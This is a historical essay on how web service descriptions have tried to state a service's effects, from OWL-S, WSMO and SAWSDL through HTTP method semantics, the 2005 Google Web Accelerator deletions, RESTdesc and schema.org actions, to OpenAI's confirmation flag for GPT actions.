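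### Conditions in the Usage Guide

The guide's answer is a short section on conditions by Akkiraju and Sapkota. They attach four rules to an operation through modelReference. The rule on the input concerns shipping. The package must weigh no more than 50 pounds and go to North America or Europe, the delivery must fall between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the customer must order at least two working days ahead. There are three rules on the output:

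- If the customer orders more than 50 pounds, the shop takes the order for only 50.
- The customer can track the order for only 30 days.
- If the goods do not arrive by the required date, the shop does not charge the account.

The last of these is the information Ana's software would need. But it is attached to the output message, even though a charge is an effect. Only the names of the references, inputRule and outputRule1 to outputRule3, give any clue to which are preconditions and which are effects. The choice of operation is also odd, since it checks whether an item is available and does not order anything.

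An appendix gives the rules in SWRL, and the input rule in WSML as well, with a warning that the group does not guarantee their correctness. The warning is justified. In one SWRL version, the first output rule amounts to "if the package weighs more than 50 pounds, it weighs 50 pounds", the same mistake that gave one card two balances in WSMO's bookseller formula. The tracking rule appears in two forms that seem to contradict each other. One ends tracking when the count reaches 30, and the other, read literally, denies it up to 30. Careful authors could have fixed these illustrations, but people who worked on semantic service descriptions professionally wrote them for the official guide to the standard.

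### Too little agreement, or too little effort

In March 2007 Florian Lautenbacher asked on a W3C list why SAWSDL had no preconditions and effects, when OWL-S, WSMO, WSDL-S and SWSF all had them. Kopecky (2007) answered that there had been "very little consensus" on how to model them when the work started, so W3C had taken the subset that people agreed on. He stressed that this was a decision about scope made before the working group existed, not a design decision by the group.

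The record supports Hendler on the lack of consensus. OWL-S, WSMO and SWSF each handled effects differently, and basic questions were still open on the mailing lists. In the same month as Hendler's complaint, Jan Ortmann started a thread, *Discussion on Modelling Effects* (2006), by asking what information preconditions and effects need to provide. He observed that a purchase changes the buyer's account balance even if the account is not an input, and that delivery happens later, so a description needs to represent time. McDermott (2006) replied in September. A standard written in 2006 would have had to choose between rival accounts whose designers were still repairing them.

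It is less clear that W3C had to rule out discussion. Members are unlikely to agree on a subject they may not discuss in meetings, and Kopecky's terms required somebody to do the hard part alone and come back with a result nobody disputed. W3C also had a more modest option, since WSDL-S had shown that a standard could label a reference as a precondition or an effect without choosing a logic. Kopecky expected a simple vocabulary of such terms to be one of the next steps. Two days before he answered Lautenbacher, his group had discussed this as possible future work, and Farrell called the ability to specify preconditions and effects the next thing to do. Amit Sheth, another WSDL-S author, warned that consensus could be difficult unless they narrowed the focus, and Kopecky thought some of the ideas sounded "researchy". The minutes mention a small shared ontology, a workshop and an exploratory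 group that might report within six months. The group's charter was due to expire at the end of June.

So the lack of consensus explains why SAWSDL has no language for effects, but not why it has no label for them. A label would have been of limited use, because a program could have found the effects in a description but would still have needed to understand whichever language the provider had used.

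The distinction Hendler wanted required neither. W3C had agreed on a flag for it and standardised it two months before SAWSDL, but agreement does not seem to have been enough for the flag to do well. In March of that year, Marsh (2007) reported to the TAG that three programs that read WSDL 2.0 files all interpreted the flag the same way, and that two that exchanged messages used it correctly to choose between GET and POST. But WSDL 2.0 had few implementations, and he could not point to any programming tool that gave developers a usable way to set the flag.

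## How few descriptions were published, and why

In 2007 Matthias Klusch's group at the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which had built the OWLS-XPlan planner, tried to count the semantic descriptions that could be found on the open web. In *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing reported 1,439 descriptions in OWL-S, WSML, WSDL-S and SAWSDL. All but 65 belonged to two test collections that researchers had assembled to evaluate matchmakers.

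### Counting descriptions

Klusch and Zhing's search program, Sousuo, used four methods. It queried Google and A9, Amazon's search engine, for file types and names typical of such descriptions. Its own crawler followed about 11.2 million links. It searched Swoogle, an index of RDF documents, for files that used the same ontologies as the descriptions it had already found. It also scanned research papers in the CiteSeer archive for links. A syntax checker then tested each file. The researchers ran Sousuo for 24 hours every two weeks from January to July 2007, and again the following winter.

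Excluding the test collections, the four methods returned 35, 29, 20 and 11 links, a total of 95, but many links turned up more than once. This is probably why Klusch and Zhing wrote "about one hundred" in their introduction and 65 in their results.

OWL-S was the most common format. The most common subjects were travel, at 17 per cent, and business, at 16 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the links, or about five, led to .com addresses, compared with 28 per cent for .org and 15 per cent for .edu. Every description came from the United States or Europe. A few university groups elsewhere told Klusch and Zhing that any descriptions they had were in repositories closed to the public.

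Klusch and Zhing checked only syntax. They did not record whether a description stated any effects or belonged to a running service, so the number of live services with a published effect could be anywhere from zero to 65. The test collections probably add little, since the version of OWLS-TC that Küster and colleagues examined contained no preconditions or effects.

Ordinary web services were much easier to find. By June 2009, Steinmetz, Lausen and Brunner had indexed more than 28,000 services from about 8,000 providers (*Web Service Search on Large Scale*, 2009). Their crawler started from service directories and the results of earlier crawls, and gave priority to addresses containing text such as "?wsdl". It checked that each file was valid WSDL and pointed to a publicly accessible service. A crawl returned more than 200,000 files, which were reduced to the 28,000 services by merging duplicates,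 because providers and others often keep several copies of one service's description.

Together the two counts give about one semantic description for every 430 ordinary services, but they are not strictly comparable. The later crawl was far better at finding WSDL files than Sousuo, which found only about 600 in December 2007. Sousuo's figures alone give a ratio of about one to nine, but Klusch and Zhing had aimed it at semantic descriptions, so it presumably missed most plain WSDL files. Even if it also missed nine in ten semantic descriptions, there would have been only about one for every 40 ordinary services found by the later crawl.

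Published descriptions were still scarce in 2010. Pedrinaci and Domingue (2010) wrote in *Toward the Next Wave of Services* that the largest public repository was probably OPOSSum, which included a test collection of about 2,500 annotated services. They judged that semantic web services had had minimal effect on the web. Both worked at the Open University, which had helped submit WSMO to W3C, and Domingue had presented the case for WSMO at the 2005 workshop, so they had no motive to understate the field's impact.

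### Descriptions that search engines could not see

Companies may have written many more descriptions and kept them private. Klusch and Zhing raised this possibility but had no evidence for or against it. In *Semantic Web Service Description*, a book chapter published soon afterwards, Klusch expected that most semantic services were in private project repositories.

In October 2006 Minsu Jang, who was preparing a case study, asked on W3C's mailing lists for examples of semantic web services in commercial or real-world use, after finding none through Google. Ed Addison replied that companies would not necessarily advertise the technology, since it was "a tool, not a product or market", and would most likely use a much reduced form of it. Shi (2006) replied to both that the field had failed. Mikhanov (2006) accepted most of Shi's arguments but still hoped for successes inside single large companies,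 where people can more easily agree on one ontology. Mikhanov gave one example, a telecommunications case from DERI, and asked the list for more.

Some private use is likely, though nobody knows how much. But the designers wanted programs to find services that their programmers had never heard of, and a program cannot find a description kept inside another company. Private use also does not explain why the researchers published so few descriptions, since much of their work was publicly funded and they had good reason to show it. Klusch granted that such a large research effort should have left a considerable number of public descriptions.

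### Waiting for ordinary web services

Uschold (2004), who worked at Boeing, offered a simple explanation a month after W3C published the OWL-S submission: "you have to learn to walk before you can run." Large companies were still only experimenting with ordinary web services. Uschold recalled an October 2003 talk by Michael Brodie of Verizon, which had won an award for innovation in information technology. Brodie said the company had implemented only one or two web services (Uschold could not remember which). He also thought web services would need about 20 years to become as mature as databases.

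Ordinary services did spread later, which allows a rough test of Uschold's explanation. Pedrinaci and Domingue cite a 2007 estimate of 4,000 services inside Verizon alone. If the shortage of ordinary services had been the main obstacle, semantic descriptions should have followed within a few years, but there is no sign of that in the 2010 figures. The explanation fits 2004 well but becomes less convincing with each later year.

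Klusch and Zhing considered whether the technology was too new. W3C had finished SAWSDL only in August 2007, during their search, and companies and researchers still regarded the technology as immature. This reasonably explains the low count of SAWSDL files, but it explains the count for OWL-S less well, because researchers had been developing OWL-S since 2001. Klusch and Zhing thought that years of work around the world should have produced more.

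Pedrinaci and Domingue thought instead that researchers had chosen the wrong kind of service. OWL-S, WSMO and SAWSDL all built on WSDL and SOAP, which companies used mainly on their own networks. There were about 28,000 public WSDL services, which was few compared with billions of web pages and only about seven times the number estimated for Verizon. Meanwhile, sites such as Flickr and Facebook were opening web APIs, simpler interfaces that programs call through ordinary web addresses, and researchers had only recently begun to study how to describe these. This explains why web APIs had no semantic descriptions, but not why almost nobody used OWL-S to describe the 28,000 WSDL services, which it could already do.

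### Work for the provider and no program to read the result

The best evidence on what practitioners thought comes from Bachlechner's *Findings of a Comprehensive SWOT Analysis* (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats). In early 2007 Bachlechner, at the University of Innsbruck, asked experts open questions about systems built on semantic web services, then had them rate the collected answers from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Thirty-eight people completed both rounds, 21 with academic and 17 with industrial backgrounds.

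Both groups saw the attraction. Researchers gave better discovery of services an average of 4.24, and practitioners gave it 4.33. They differed more about the obstacles:

| Statement | Researchers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| The technologies are immature | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Descriptions add overhead | 4.16 | 4.00 |
| Initial start-up costs are high | 4.42 | 3.54 |
| Semantics are difficult to describe | 4.39 | 3.69 |
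| Convincing case studies are unavailable | 4.22 | 3.58 |
| Effective tools are lacking | 3.94 | 4.23 |
| Industrial commitment is lacking | 3.35 | 4.08 |
| Vendors have limited interest | 3.17 | 4.08 |

Researchers worried most about cost and difficulty, which they had experienced when writing descriptions. Practitioners worried more about whether anyone would supply and support the technology. The comparison uses averages over small groups, so a gap of a few tenths means little. Bachlechner recruited the panel from conference participants, authors and members of relevant initiatives, so it probably included few people from companies that had considered the technology and rejected it.

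The practitioners' concern makes sense from the provider's side. In *The Semantic Web*, a review of two decades of criticism, Hogan argues for and against ten common objections, without necessarily holding either view. One is a chicken-and-egg problem. Publishers have no reason to provide structured data until programs use it, and nobody builds the programs until there is data. Supporters of linked data (RDF data that links to other RDF data) persuaded many organisations to publish by implicitly promising that applications would follow. Few applications did, and many datasets disappeared. By one 2013 estimate, about 29 per cent of 427 public query services had gone offline.

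Composition makes the problem worse. Ana's software can plan Ben's present only if the bank, the bookshop and the courier have all described their services. Whichever business describes its service first gains nothing until the others describe theirs, and none of the three can make the others do so.

The effort of writing descriptions was probably not the main obstacle, because few appeared even when an easier format was available. OWL-S asks for a profile, a process model and a grounding, whereas a provider can annotate a WSDL operation in SAWSDL with a single attribute. In 2010, Pedrinaci and Domingue still found no significant body of annotations on the web. A provider who added the attribute in 2007 would have had almost nobody to read it, since Klusch and Zhing knew of almost no public software that supported the new standard, beyond one project's own infrastructure and search engine.

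The single attribute also takes less work to write than to use, because somebody still has to write the scripts that convert data to and from the service's XML. Pedrinaci and Domingue described that as laborious manual work, and the scripts break when the data format changes slightly. The effort of writing descriptions therefore mattered, but the lack of any benefit mattered more, since even a little work is hard to justify when no program will use the result.

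### Programmers with documentation

People were combining web services anyway, by hand. When Pedrinaci and Domingue wrote their paper, the directory ProgrammableWeb listed 2,000 web APIs and 4,800 mashups, which are applications that combine data from several sites. Most of these APIs had no machine-readable description, not even a WSDL file. Providers explained them on ordinary web pages, which programmers read to write their code.

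Pedrinaci and Domingue called this work tedious and thought light descriptions would lead to many more services and applications. They may have been right, but the mashups show that people who had a use for an API managed without such descriptions. The provider had to write documentation for human readers anyway. A programmer who had read it once could call the service any number of times, so a formal description could save at most that one reading.

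Formal descriptions could have saved more work if they had removed the programmer entirely, as the designers had hoped. By the time Klusch wrote his chapter, the field's own contest, the Semantic Web Service Challenge, had a more modest aim. It tried to measure how little programming a team needed to adapt its system to new services. Klusch took this as an admission that nobody could fully automate the composition of unknown services, and called that goal a kind of "Holy Grail". If a programmer has to take part anyway, the alternative to formal semantics is a page of English, which the programmer can already read. Klusch also reported doubts about whether practical applications with people in the loop needed formal semantics at all, and considered the question completely open.

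### Ontology experts and tools

Practitioners in Bachlechner's study strongly agreed that software engineers are not ontology experts, and researchers rated the same statement 3.89. Pedrinaci and Domingue wrote that highly trained staff had to produce most annotations from scratch, which made semantic web services a niche technology for specialists.

Good tools might have hidden the logic from ordinary developers. Klusch found plenty of research software, particularly for OWL-S, but hardly any that the public could easily use to write or share descriptions. WSML had even less support, with no planner for composing services and only one full matchmaker, a research prototype.

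Hogan's review contains a good counter-argument to the claim that a lack of expertise caused low adoption. The 2016 standard for SQL, the usual language for querying databases, runs to 1,732 pages, and most people who use SQL know only a small part of it. Developers learn a difficult language when it is useful enough, so the lack of expertise was partly a result of low adoption as well as a cause of it. The same is true of the lack of tools, because software companies build tools for languages that have users.

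Effects are harder to describe than inputs and outputs. A developer can describe an input by picking a class from a list that software provides. Describing an effect takes a formula with variables that covers the state before and after the service runs. Even specialists had trouble writing these formulas, and an on-screen form would not have prevented the mistakes in the SWSF group's bookseller example or the SAWSDL guide.

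### The need to agree

Shi thought the field had failed for lack of agreement. W3C's architects had written that a client and a provider must agree on what the service means, or at least hold views of it that do not conflict. In Shi's account, the leading researchers assumed that providers would never agree, so they let each provider describe its service in its own terms and relied on a shared ontology to connect the descriptions. But a shared ontology is itself an agreement. Providers who could agree on one could have agreed directly on what their services do, and then ordinary programs would have been enough.

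The argument is strong within a single industry. If all booksellers adopt the same operation for selling a book, a programmer can write one client for all of them. It is weaker across industries, because banks, bookshops and courier firms have no reason to set standards together, and a few common terms such as "payment" might still let a program connect their services. Hogan replies to the same objection that the Semantic Web benefits from agreement but doesn't require it everywhere. Medicine has a large shared vocabulary, SNOMED CT. Among 1,014 RDF datasets in one crawl, 69 per cent used FOAF, a small vocabulary for describing people, and 56 per cent used Dublin Core, which covers details such as a document's author and title.

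Web services had no shared vocabulary comparable to FOAF, which describes people. Research groups were still proposing rival frameworks for describing what services do, and Pedrinaci and Domingue thought this fragmentation had harmed adoption. W3C raised similar concerns when it published the WSMO submission, complaining in a response quoted by Klusch that the group had worked "in isolation of the W3C standards" and had not clearly explained or justified the differences.

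In Bachlechner's study, practitioners rated prior agreement on standards 4.33 as a driver of adoption, and researchers rated it 3.95. The lack of agreement on how detailed a description should be worried researchers (4.38) much more than practitioners (3.31). Companies waiting for a single standard may not care much how detailed it is.

However, the quarrel over logics cannot explain the whole shortage, because it concerned only preconditions and effects. OWL-S had used OWL classes for inputs and outputs from the start, and providers could have described those alone, as OWLS-TC did for hundreds of services. Hardly any provider did, so something more general than a missing logic for effects must have stopped them.

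### Companies that knew their partners

Bussler, who had co-edited the 2005 plan for a semantic services architecture and helped write WSMO, came to doubt that programs would soon have an open market of services to search. In *The Myth of Open Web Services*, Petrie and Bussler (2008) argued that problems of trust, reliability and mismatched data made free and varied services, with tools to combine them, unlikely in the near future. They instead expected "service parks", in which services would be reliable and their data would fit together more easily. Each park's owner would run this environment and build trust through its brand.

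Evidence from companies, most of it indirect, supports the same conclusion. Pedrinaci and Domingue wrote that companies had been reluctant to publish services on the web, and gave this as one reason for the failure of the public UDDI registry. *Requirements for Implementing Business Process Models through Composition of Semantic Web Services*, Weber's paper from SAP, another of WSMO's backers, acknowledged that companies had not broadly adopted automated composition. Weber thought this was partly because nobody had clearly formulated what businesses required, and listed 14 requirements. Bachlechner's researchers gave an average rating of 4.06 to the statement that the field had paid limited attention to business needs.

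A company that orders goods from the same supplier every week doesn't need a program to find that supplier. It needs to know the price, when the goods will arrive, and who pays if they don't. Partners normally settle this in a contract, which a court can enforce. An OWL-S effect such as "the buyer owns the book" states some of what a contract would, but it gives the buyer no remedy if the book never comes. It therefore adds little to a contract with a known partner and can't replace a contract with a stranger.

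Using descriptions inside a single company, as Mikhanov hoped, avoids the problem of trust. A manager can tell staff to agree on an ontology, and nobody has to worry about a malicious provider. But staff can also ask the colleague who runs a service what it does, so they have less need for a description. Asking may not be practical with 4,000 services, so a large company might still have gained something from descriptions. Pedrinaci and Domingue do not mention any company using them on a large scale.

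### Nobody checked whether descriptions were true

Hogan's review gives several reasons to distrust published data. One crawl of about 4 million RDF documents found 301,000 logical inconsistencies, all but about 7,000 of which concerned datatypes, such as text where a number should be. A program that draws conclusions from faulty data can produce nonsense, and a dishonest publisher could exploit this. The reply is that search engines face the same problem with ordinary pages and handle it by estimating which sources are reliable. Programs can likewise give more weight to trusted sources, and can show users how they reached a result.

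That reply only partly covers effects. A reasoner can find text in a number field or contradictory statements, but it can't detect a bookseller's false promise to keep addresses private. Links from other sites might indicate that the bookseller is popular, but customers who don't know it sold their addresses will link to it too.

The difficulty of checking whether a description is true probably did little to keep providers from writing descriptions. None of the statements in Bachlechner's lists of the most important weaknesses and threats concerns whether a description is true. Petrie and Bussler did name trust, but as an obstacle to open web services in general. A provider loses nothing when readers cannot check its description, and in the 2000s there were too few readers for a false one to do much harm. If descriptions had become common, clients would have had to deal with the problem,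 starting with descriptions of effects.

### What held back effects in particular

Supporters could point out that other semantic data did spread. By 2007, Swoogle had indexed more than half a million RDF sources. By 2010, the BBC and the British and American governments were releasing linked data. By 2014, more than 700,000 websites carried markup in the schema.org vocabulary, and search engines rewarded those sites with more eye-catching results.

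In May 2019 Hogan sent a questionnaire to W3C's Semantic Web mailing list and received 113 responses. Most respondents thought that the original vision, in which software agents carry out tasks for people across the web, remained mostly or completely unrealised. Even so, 76 expected Semantic Web technologies to play a significant or key role in the web's future. Hogan warned that the results might be biased in favour of the Semantic Web because he had surveyed experts on such a list.

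The spread of data shows that ordinary organisations would publish in formats of this kind when they had a use for them, so RDF was not the decisive obstacle. It does not show that service descriptions would have spread with more time. Pedrinaci and Domingue, who remained optimistic, observed that people were marking up many kinds of data but not annotating functions in any significant numbers. A search engine can use a fact about a book, such as its author, straight away, but a description of how to buy the book is useful only when some program is ready to buy it. In 2010 few people had such a program or would have trusted one with their card number.

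The lack of such programs, the availability of documentation and the preference for known partners discouraged people from publishing descriptions of any kind. Several other obstacles applied only to effects, or far more to effects than to inputs and outputs.

One reason was that many public services had no effects worth describing, although Martin and colleagues had defined services by their ability to change the world. The sites that opened web APIs mostly gave access to their data, which mashups combined. A mashup that puts photographs on a map changes nothing that a planner would need to know about. Even Amazon's public service went no further than filling a shopping cart. For most public services, a description of inputs and outputs would have been nearly complete.

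Another reason was that outsiders could not supply the missing descriptions. Steinmetz and colleagues used software to describe services without waiting for providers to annotate them. It recorded each service's provider, related documents, hosting country, availability and response times in RDF. All of this can be observed from outside or worked out from public files. Effects usually cannot, because a WSDL file has no place for them and a test call to a shop might place a real order. Descriptions of effects have to come from the provider, or from someone willing to read the documentation for each of 28,000 services.

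Researchers' programs mostly matched services on inputs and outputs, so even in a laboratory a provider would have gained little by writing a careful effect formula. W3C left preconditions and effects out of SAWSDL, which removed the last common place to put them. This probably made little difference to how many people wrote them, because providers ignored the parts of SAWSDL that W3C did standardise.

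## Simpler descriptions: HTTP methods, lightweight annotations and schema.org actions

Companies ignored SAWSDL, but nearly all of them already used a much cruder description of effects, the HTTP method. Every request in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, names a method such as GET or POST, and any program that handles the request can tell from it roughly what the sender wants to happen.

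### Safe and idempotent methods

In 1996, HTTP/1.0 already stated that a GET request should only retrieve information (the section on safe methods is reproduced in Connected's *Safe Methods*). *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, published as RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if the client asks for no change of state, which is also what the term means in web architecture generally. It defines a method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one.

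| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent | Example at Ana's bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of what is at this address | Yes | Yes | Read the page about *Emma* |
| PUT | Replace what is at this address with the enclosed version | No | Yes | Change the delivery address |
| DELETE | Remove what is at this address | No | Yes | Cancel a reservation |
| POST | Process the enclosed data in whatever way this address defines | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Order the book |

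The definitions cover what the client asks for, and the server may do more. A PUT request that replaces the current version of an article may also create an entry in the article's history. DELETE asks the server to stop offering something at an address, but the server may keep the data. Fielding writes of PUT that "the exact effect is only known by the origin server". The standard counts a click on an advertisement as safe even though it may charge the advertiser, because the person who clicked did not request the charge. The safety flag in WSDL 2.0 has the same limit.

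This describes much less than an OWL-S effect formula does, but a lot of software acts on it. Caches store and reuse responses to GET requests. When a successful PUT or DELETE passes through a cache, the cache discards its stored responses for that address, since they are probably out of date. Search engines' crawlers follow links with GET. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, content must be available through GET to appear in Google's search results. Google's crawlers also send other methods, including DELETE, but the five less common ones make up under 1.5 per cent of their requests and come from JavaScript that runs when a crawler renders a page.

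The second property determines whether software can safely repeat a request. Suppose Ana's software orders *Emma* and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The software cannot tell whether the shop received the order, and if it sends the POST request again, Ana may get two copies. Repeating a PUT or DELETE wastes a call at most. As ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* explains, the standard therefore advises clients not to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically unless they know that repeating it is harmless or that the first attempt had no effect. It forbids proxies, the programs that relay requests, to repeat one at all. Nottingham noted in a 2016 IETF draft that some clients and intermediaries do retry automatically, but not consistently. Many services now let the client attach a unique key to a POST request so that the server can recognise a repeat.

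The HTTP method works as a label partly because every request must include one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the HTTP standards, also tried an optional label. *The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) defined a header that let a server declare a particular request safe to repeat. It was meant mainly for harmless POST requests, which browsers could then repeat in a more user-friendly way. The IETF retired the header in December 2021 with five other experiments, citing "no evidence of widespread use". The header carried about as much information as the choice between GET and POST, so the amount of information cannot explain why it failed.

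Search requests are sometimes too long to fit in an address, so developers send them by POST, and caches and retrying clients then have to treat them as possibly harmful. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) describes a new method that sends its input the way POST does but is explicitly safe and idempotent. Providers benefit from labelling a request this way, because responses can then be cached and clients can retry automatically. The label also means the same thing everywhere, because the IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP* forbids applications to redefine what a method means.

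### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing, partly by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Safe methods are supposed to make this possible, since a program that sends only GET requests should change nothing.

The next day, users told the Chicago software company 37signals that their pages were disappearing from Backpack, a personal organiser it had launched that week. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, traced the problem to Google's program, which was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". Backpack's delete links sent GET requests. JavaScript confirmation boxes did not help, because the program fetched the address without running the script. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, also reported complaints about deleted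 accounts in Backpack and Basecamp, the company's project management tool. A reader of Fried's post wrote that the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Other people could not stay logged in to their email because the program kept following the sign-out link.

Developers had been breaking the rule about GET for years with few consequences. *google web accelerator vs rails* (2005) explains that crawlers and caches do not log in, so they never reached the pages with delete links. Web Accelerator ran in the browser and had access to everything its user saw. Commenters recalled an earlier warning, when crawlers set off the "revert" links on the public site of Instiki, a wiki program by David Heinemeier Hansson, who also worked at 37signals. Reverting a wiki page destroys nothing, so the damage was easy to repair and developers kept breaking the rule.

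HTML made it easier to label an unsafe action as safe than to label it correctly. An ordinary link always sends GET, which HTTP defines as safe. A developer who wanted POST needed JavaScript or a form with a button, and many thought buttons ugly. A link was therefore declared safe even if its author had not thought about safety, whereas a WSDL 2.0 operation carried no safety assertion in that case.

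Google had apparently expected some mislabelling. Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that the program skipped links containing a question mark, because addresses that carry out an action usually have one. After learning about 37signals, she conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Many newer sites used addresses like /page/delete/5, which a program cannot distinguish from the address of an article. Early testers disagreed about which links the program followed, and at least one found his delete links untouched.

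### Who was at fault, and who changed

The HTTP standard of the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve data. In the IETF's terminology, that wording allows exceptions for good reasons, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, argued that a password-protected page could be an exception. He soon changed his mind, for a reason unrelated to Google. A malicious website can make a visitor's browser send a GET request to another site where the visitor is logged in, so a delete link that uses GET was dangerous even behind a password.

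Programmer Ian Bicking blamed Google, arguing that everyone who used the web knew GET was not always safe, and that the Mozilla browser fetched pages in advance only where a site had asked for it. He also noted that neither label fits opening an email, which should be a plain link but marks the message as read. A commenter on Heinemeier Hansson's *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* considered a separate marker, rel="destructive", for links that programs should leave alone. The commenter thought it would work, but called getting every site to use it "wishful thinking".

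The mislabelled sites that had lost data changed quickly. Within 30 minutes of finding the cause, 37signals blocked the program by refusing requests whose header marked them as advance fetches. According to Heinemeier Hansson in *Google*, Backpack switched to POST on 6 May, though he still wanted Google to recall the program. He had also created Ruby on Rails, the framework behind Backpack, and promised that it would make POST as easy to use as an ordinary link. A July release added a one-line command for a button that sends POST, and by October a link could do the same. *Rails is Web Architecture Friendly* (2006) describes how, by the following April, the starter code Rails generated accepted requests to create, update or destroy a record only by POST, under the comment "GETs should be safe". The current Rails documentation, *Action View Navigation Helpers*, still recommends the button as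 protection against "search bots or accelerators".

So one framework put the right label into the code of many programmers who had never read the HTTP standard. Developers of Seaside, another framework, faced the same choice. In *Something seaside developers need to be aware of*, Benjamin (2005) described links that send POST as the most correct solution and blocking Google's program as a quick hack.

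Google stopped offering the download about a week after the launch, saying the program had reached its "maximum capacity of users" (MediaPost, *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator*, 2005). A Google representative denied any connection with the security fears about the program (Digital Trends, *Google Pulls Plug on Accelerator Downloads*). Many webmasters did not believe this, but Battelle wrote that a credible source had told him capacity really was the limit (*Google Is Not Limitless*, 2005). It is unclear whether the deletions played a part.

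The program returned in October. Bicking's *Google at it again* (2005) reports that it had apparently stopped sending the header that sites had used to block it. It also now seemed to skip links containing a question mark, which Mayer had said it did from the start. Sites that had only blocked the program were exposed again, but not those that had switched to POST. Google withdrew Web Accelerator for good in 2008.

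A wrong OWL-S effect could remain in a file for years because no program depended on it. The wrong label on Backpack's links lasted two days after Google released software that acted on it, but users discovered the mistake by losing data. The opposite mistake, failing to mark a read-only operation as safe, still goes unnoticed. If a shop sends its price queries by POST, nothing breaks, and the shop only misses out on caching and retries that nobody knew were possible.

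### WSMO-Lite, hRESTS and SA-REST

Researchers on semantic services were also looking for something smaller. Jacek Kopecky, who had chaired the SAWSDL group, helped to design WSMO-Lite, which he and colleagues published in 2008 and submitted to W3C in 2010. It is a vocabulary of a few RDF classes for the things a SAWSDL reference can point to. Two of them are Condition and Effect. In simplified notation, the bookseller's file would look like this:

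```
operation BuyBook
    modelReference    shop#CardValid, shop#BookSold

shop#CardValid        a Condition, with a formula
shop#BookSold         an Effect, with a formula
```

WSMO-Lite added the label for effects that SAWSDL lacked and, like WSDL-S, let providers choose which logic to use. Providers who did not want to write formulas could instead point to a category, such as "book selling", in a published classification.

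Most web APIs had no WSDL file to annotate, so Kopecky and others designed hRESTS, a set of class names that a provider adds to the HTML of its documentation page to mark an operation's address, method, inputs and outputs. hRESTS has no class name for effects, although the HTTP method gives a rough idea of them. An extension, MicroWSMO, adds links to concepts, which can include WSMO-Lite's conditions and effects. SA-REST, from Amit Sheth's group, also annotates HTML pages. Its three properties attach a subject area or a concept to a piece of the page, and none is specific to effects.

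hRESTS annotations take little work to add, since the provider has already written the page. But their documented use is mostly in research projects, such as the editors and the service registry that the Open University and its partners built. As with SAWSDL, no large program read the annotations.

### RESTdesc: effects as rules

RESTdesc, which Ruben Verborgh and colleagues at Ghent University introduced in 2011, kept preconditions and effects in full. A description is a rule in Notation3, a language that extends RDF with variables and implication. The bookseller's rule, simplified, is:

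```
{ ?buyer holds ?card.   ?book hasOrderPage ?page. }
=>
{ There is a request:  POST ?card to ?page, answered with ?receipt.
  ?buyer owns ?book. }
```

The upper half is the precondition, and the lower half contains the HTTP request to send and the facts that will be true afterwards. To find out how Ana can come to own *Emma*, a general reasoner tries to prove that she does, and the proof it finds lists the requests to make. The client sends the first one, adds the real answer to its facts, and looks for a new proof. This approach needs no special planner, because the reasoner automatically links a rule that produces a fact to a rule that requires it. It also drops the separate description of message formats that OWL-S kept in its grounding.

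Plain implication has a limitation already seen in WSMO's formula. A rule can add the fact that Ana owns the book but cannot remove the fact that the shop owns it. RESTdesc therefore suits services whose calls mostly add information, such as one that produces a thumbnail of a picture, better than it suits a shop or a bank. Its published applications are largely demonstrations by the Ghent group and its collaborators.

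### schema.org actions

Schema.org is the vocabulary that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex set up in 2011 so that websites could mark up facts for search engines. In April 2014 it gained a way to describe what a user can do with a thing. The bookseller could add this to its page about *Emma*, again in simplified notation:

```
Book "Emma"
    potentialAction    BuyAction
        target         https://shop.example/buy/emma
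        price          12 euros
```

In schema.org, the name of an action class indicates its effect. Schema.org defines BuyAction in one English sentence, as giving money to a seller in exchange for goods or services, and programmers write software that treats it accordingly. A program cannot derive from this definition that the card's balance will fall, but it can show a "Buy" button and treat pressing it as spending money, which is roughly what Hendler had asked W3C for in 2006. The vocabulary has dozens of such verbs, including ones for reserving, subscribing and cancelling.

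Gmail began to read markup of this kind in 2013, before schema.org had finished it. The sender of an email can include a ConfirmAction, for instance to approve an expense report, and Gmail then shows a button next to the subject line. When the user clicks it, Google sends a POST request to the sender's server. In Gmail, a user can carry out a ConfirmAction only once but can repeat a SaveAction. A sender first has to register with Google, authenticate its mail and have drawn few spam complaints. Google, as the consumer of the labels, decides whose to act on and can stop acting on them, whereas the companies that designed semantic web services had no comparable gatekeeper. Google does not seem to have published how many senders registered.

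The other large use was in search. From 2014 a site could declare a SearchAction with the address of its own search page, and Google might then show a search box for that site in its results. A search changes nothing, so this label was for finding a function, not for warning anyone. It spread widely because software such as the popular WordPress plugin Yoast SEO adds it to a site's pages without the owner having to know that it exists. Google removed the search box in November 2024, saying that people were using it less, and told site owners that they could leave the markup in place because it would cause no problems.

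## Labels for the consequences of AI agent tools, 2023 to 2026

Gmail's buttons sent a request only when a person clicked them. In 2023, AI assistants began to choose and send such requests themselves, so the companies behind them needed a rule for when the assistants should stop and ask the user. The companies had less need for a formal language for finding or combining services, because a language model can do both using a tool's name and plain-English description. The labels the companies introduced serve mainly to warn the user.

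### OpenAI's consequential flag

In 2023 OpenAI let its users build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can call outside APIs through what OpenAI calls actions. The builder describes each API in OpenAPI, a common format for listing an API's addresses, HTTP methods and inputs, and can add the field x-openai-isConsequential to any operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* defines three cases:

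| Value of the field | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| true | Asks the user to confirm before every call |
| false | Shows an "always allow" button, so the user can stop the questions |
| missing | Treats GET operations as false and all others as true |

The field therefore determines whether the user may waive later confirmations. The notes give an example of a "consequential" action, booking a hotel room and paying for it on the user's behalf, but do not define the term.

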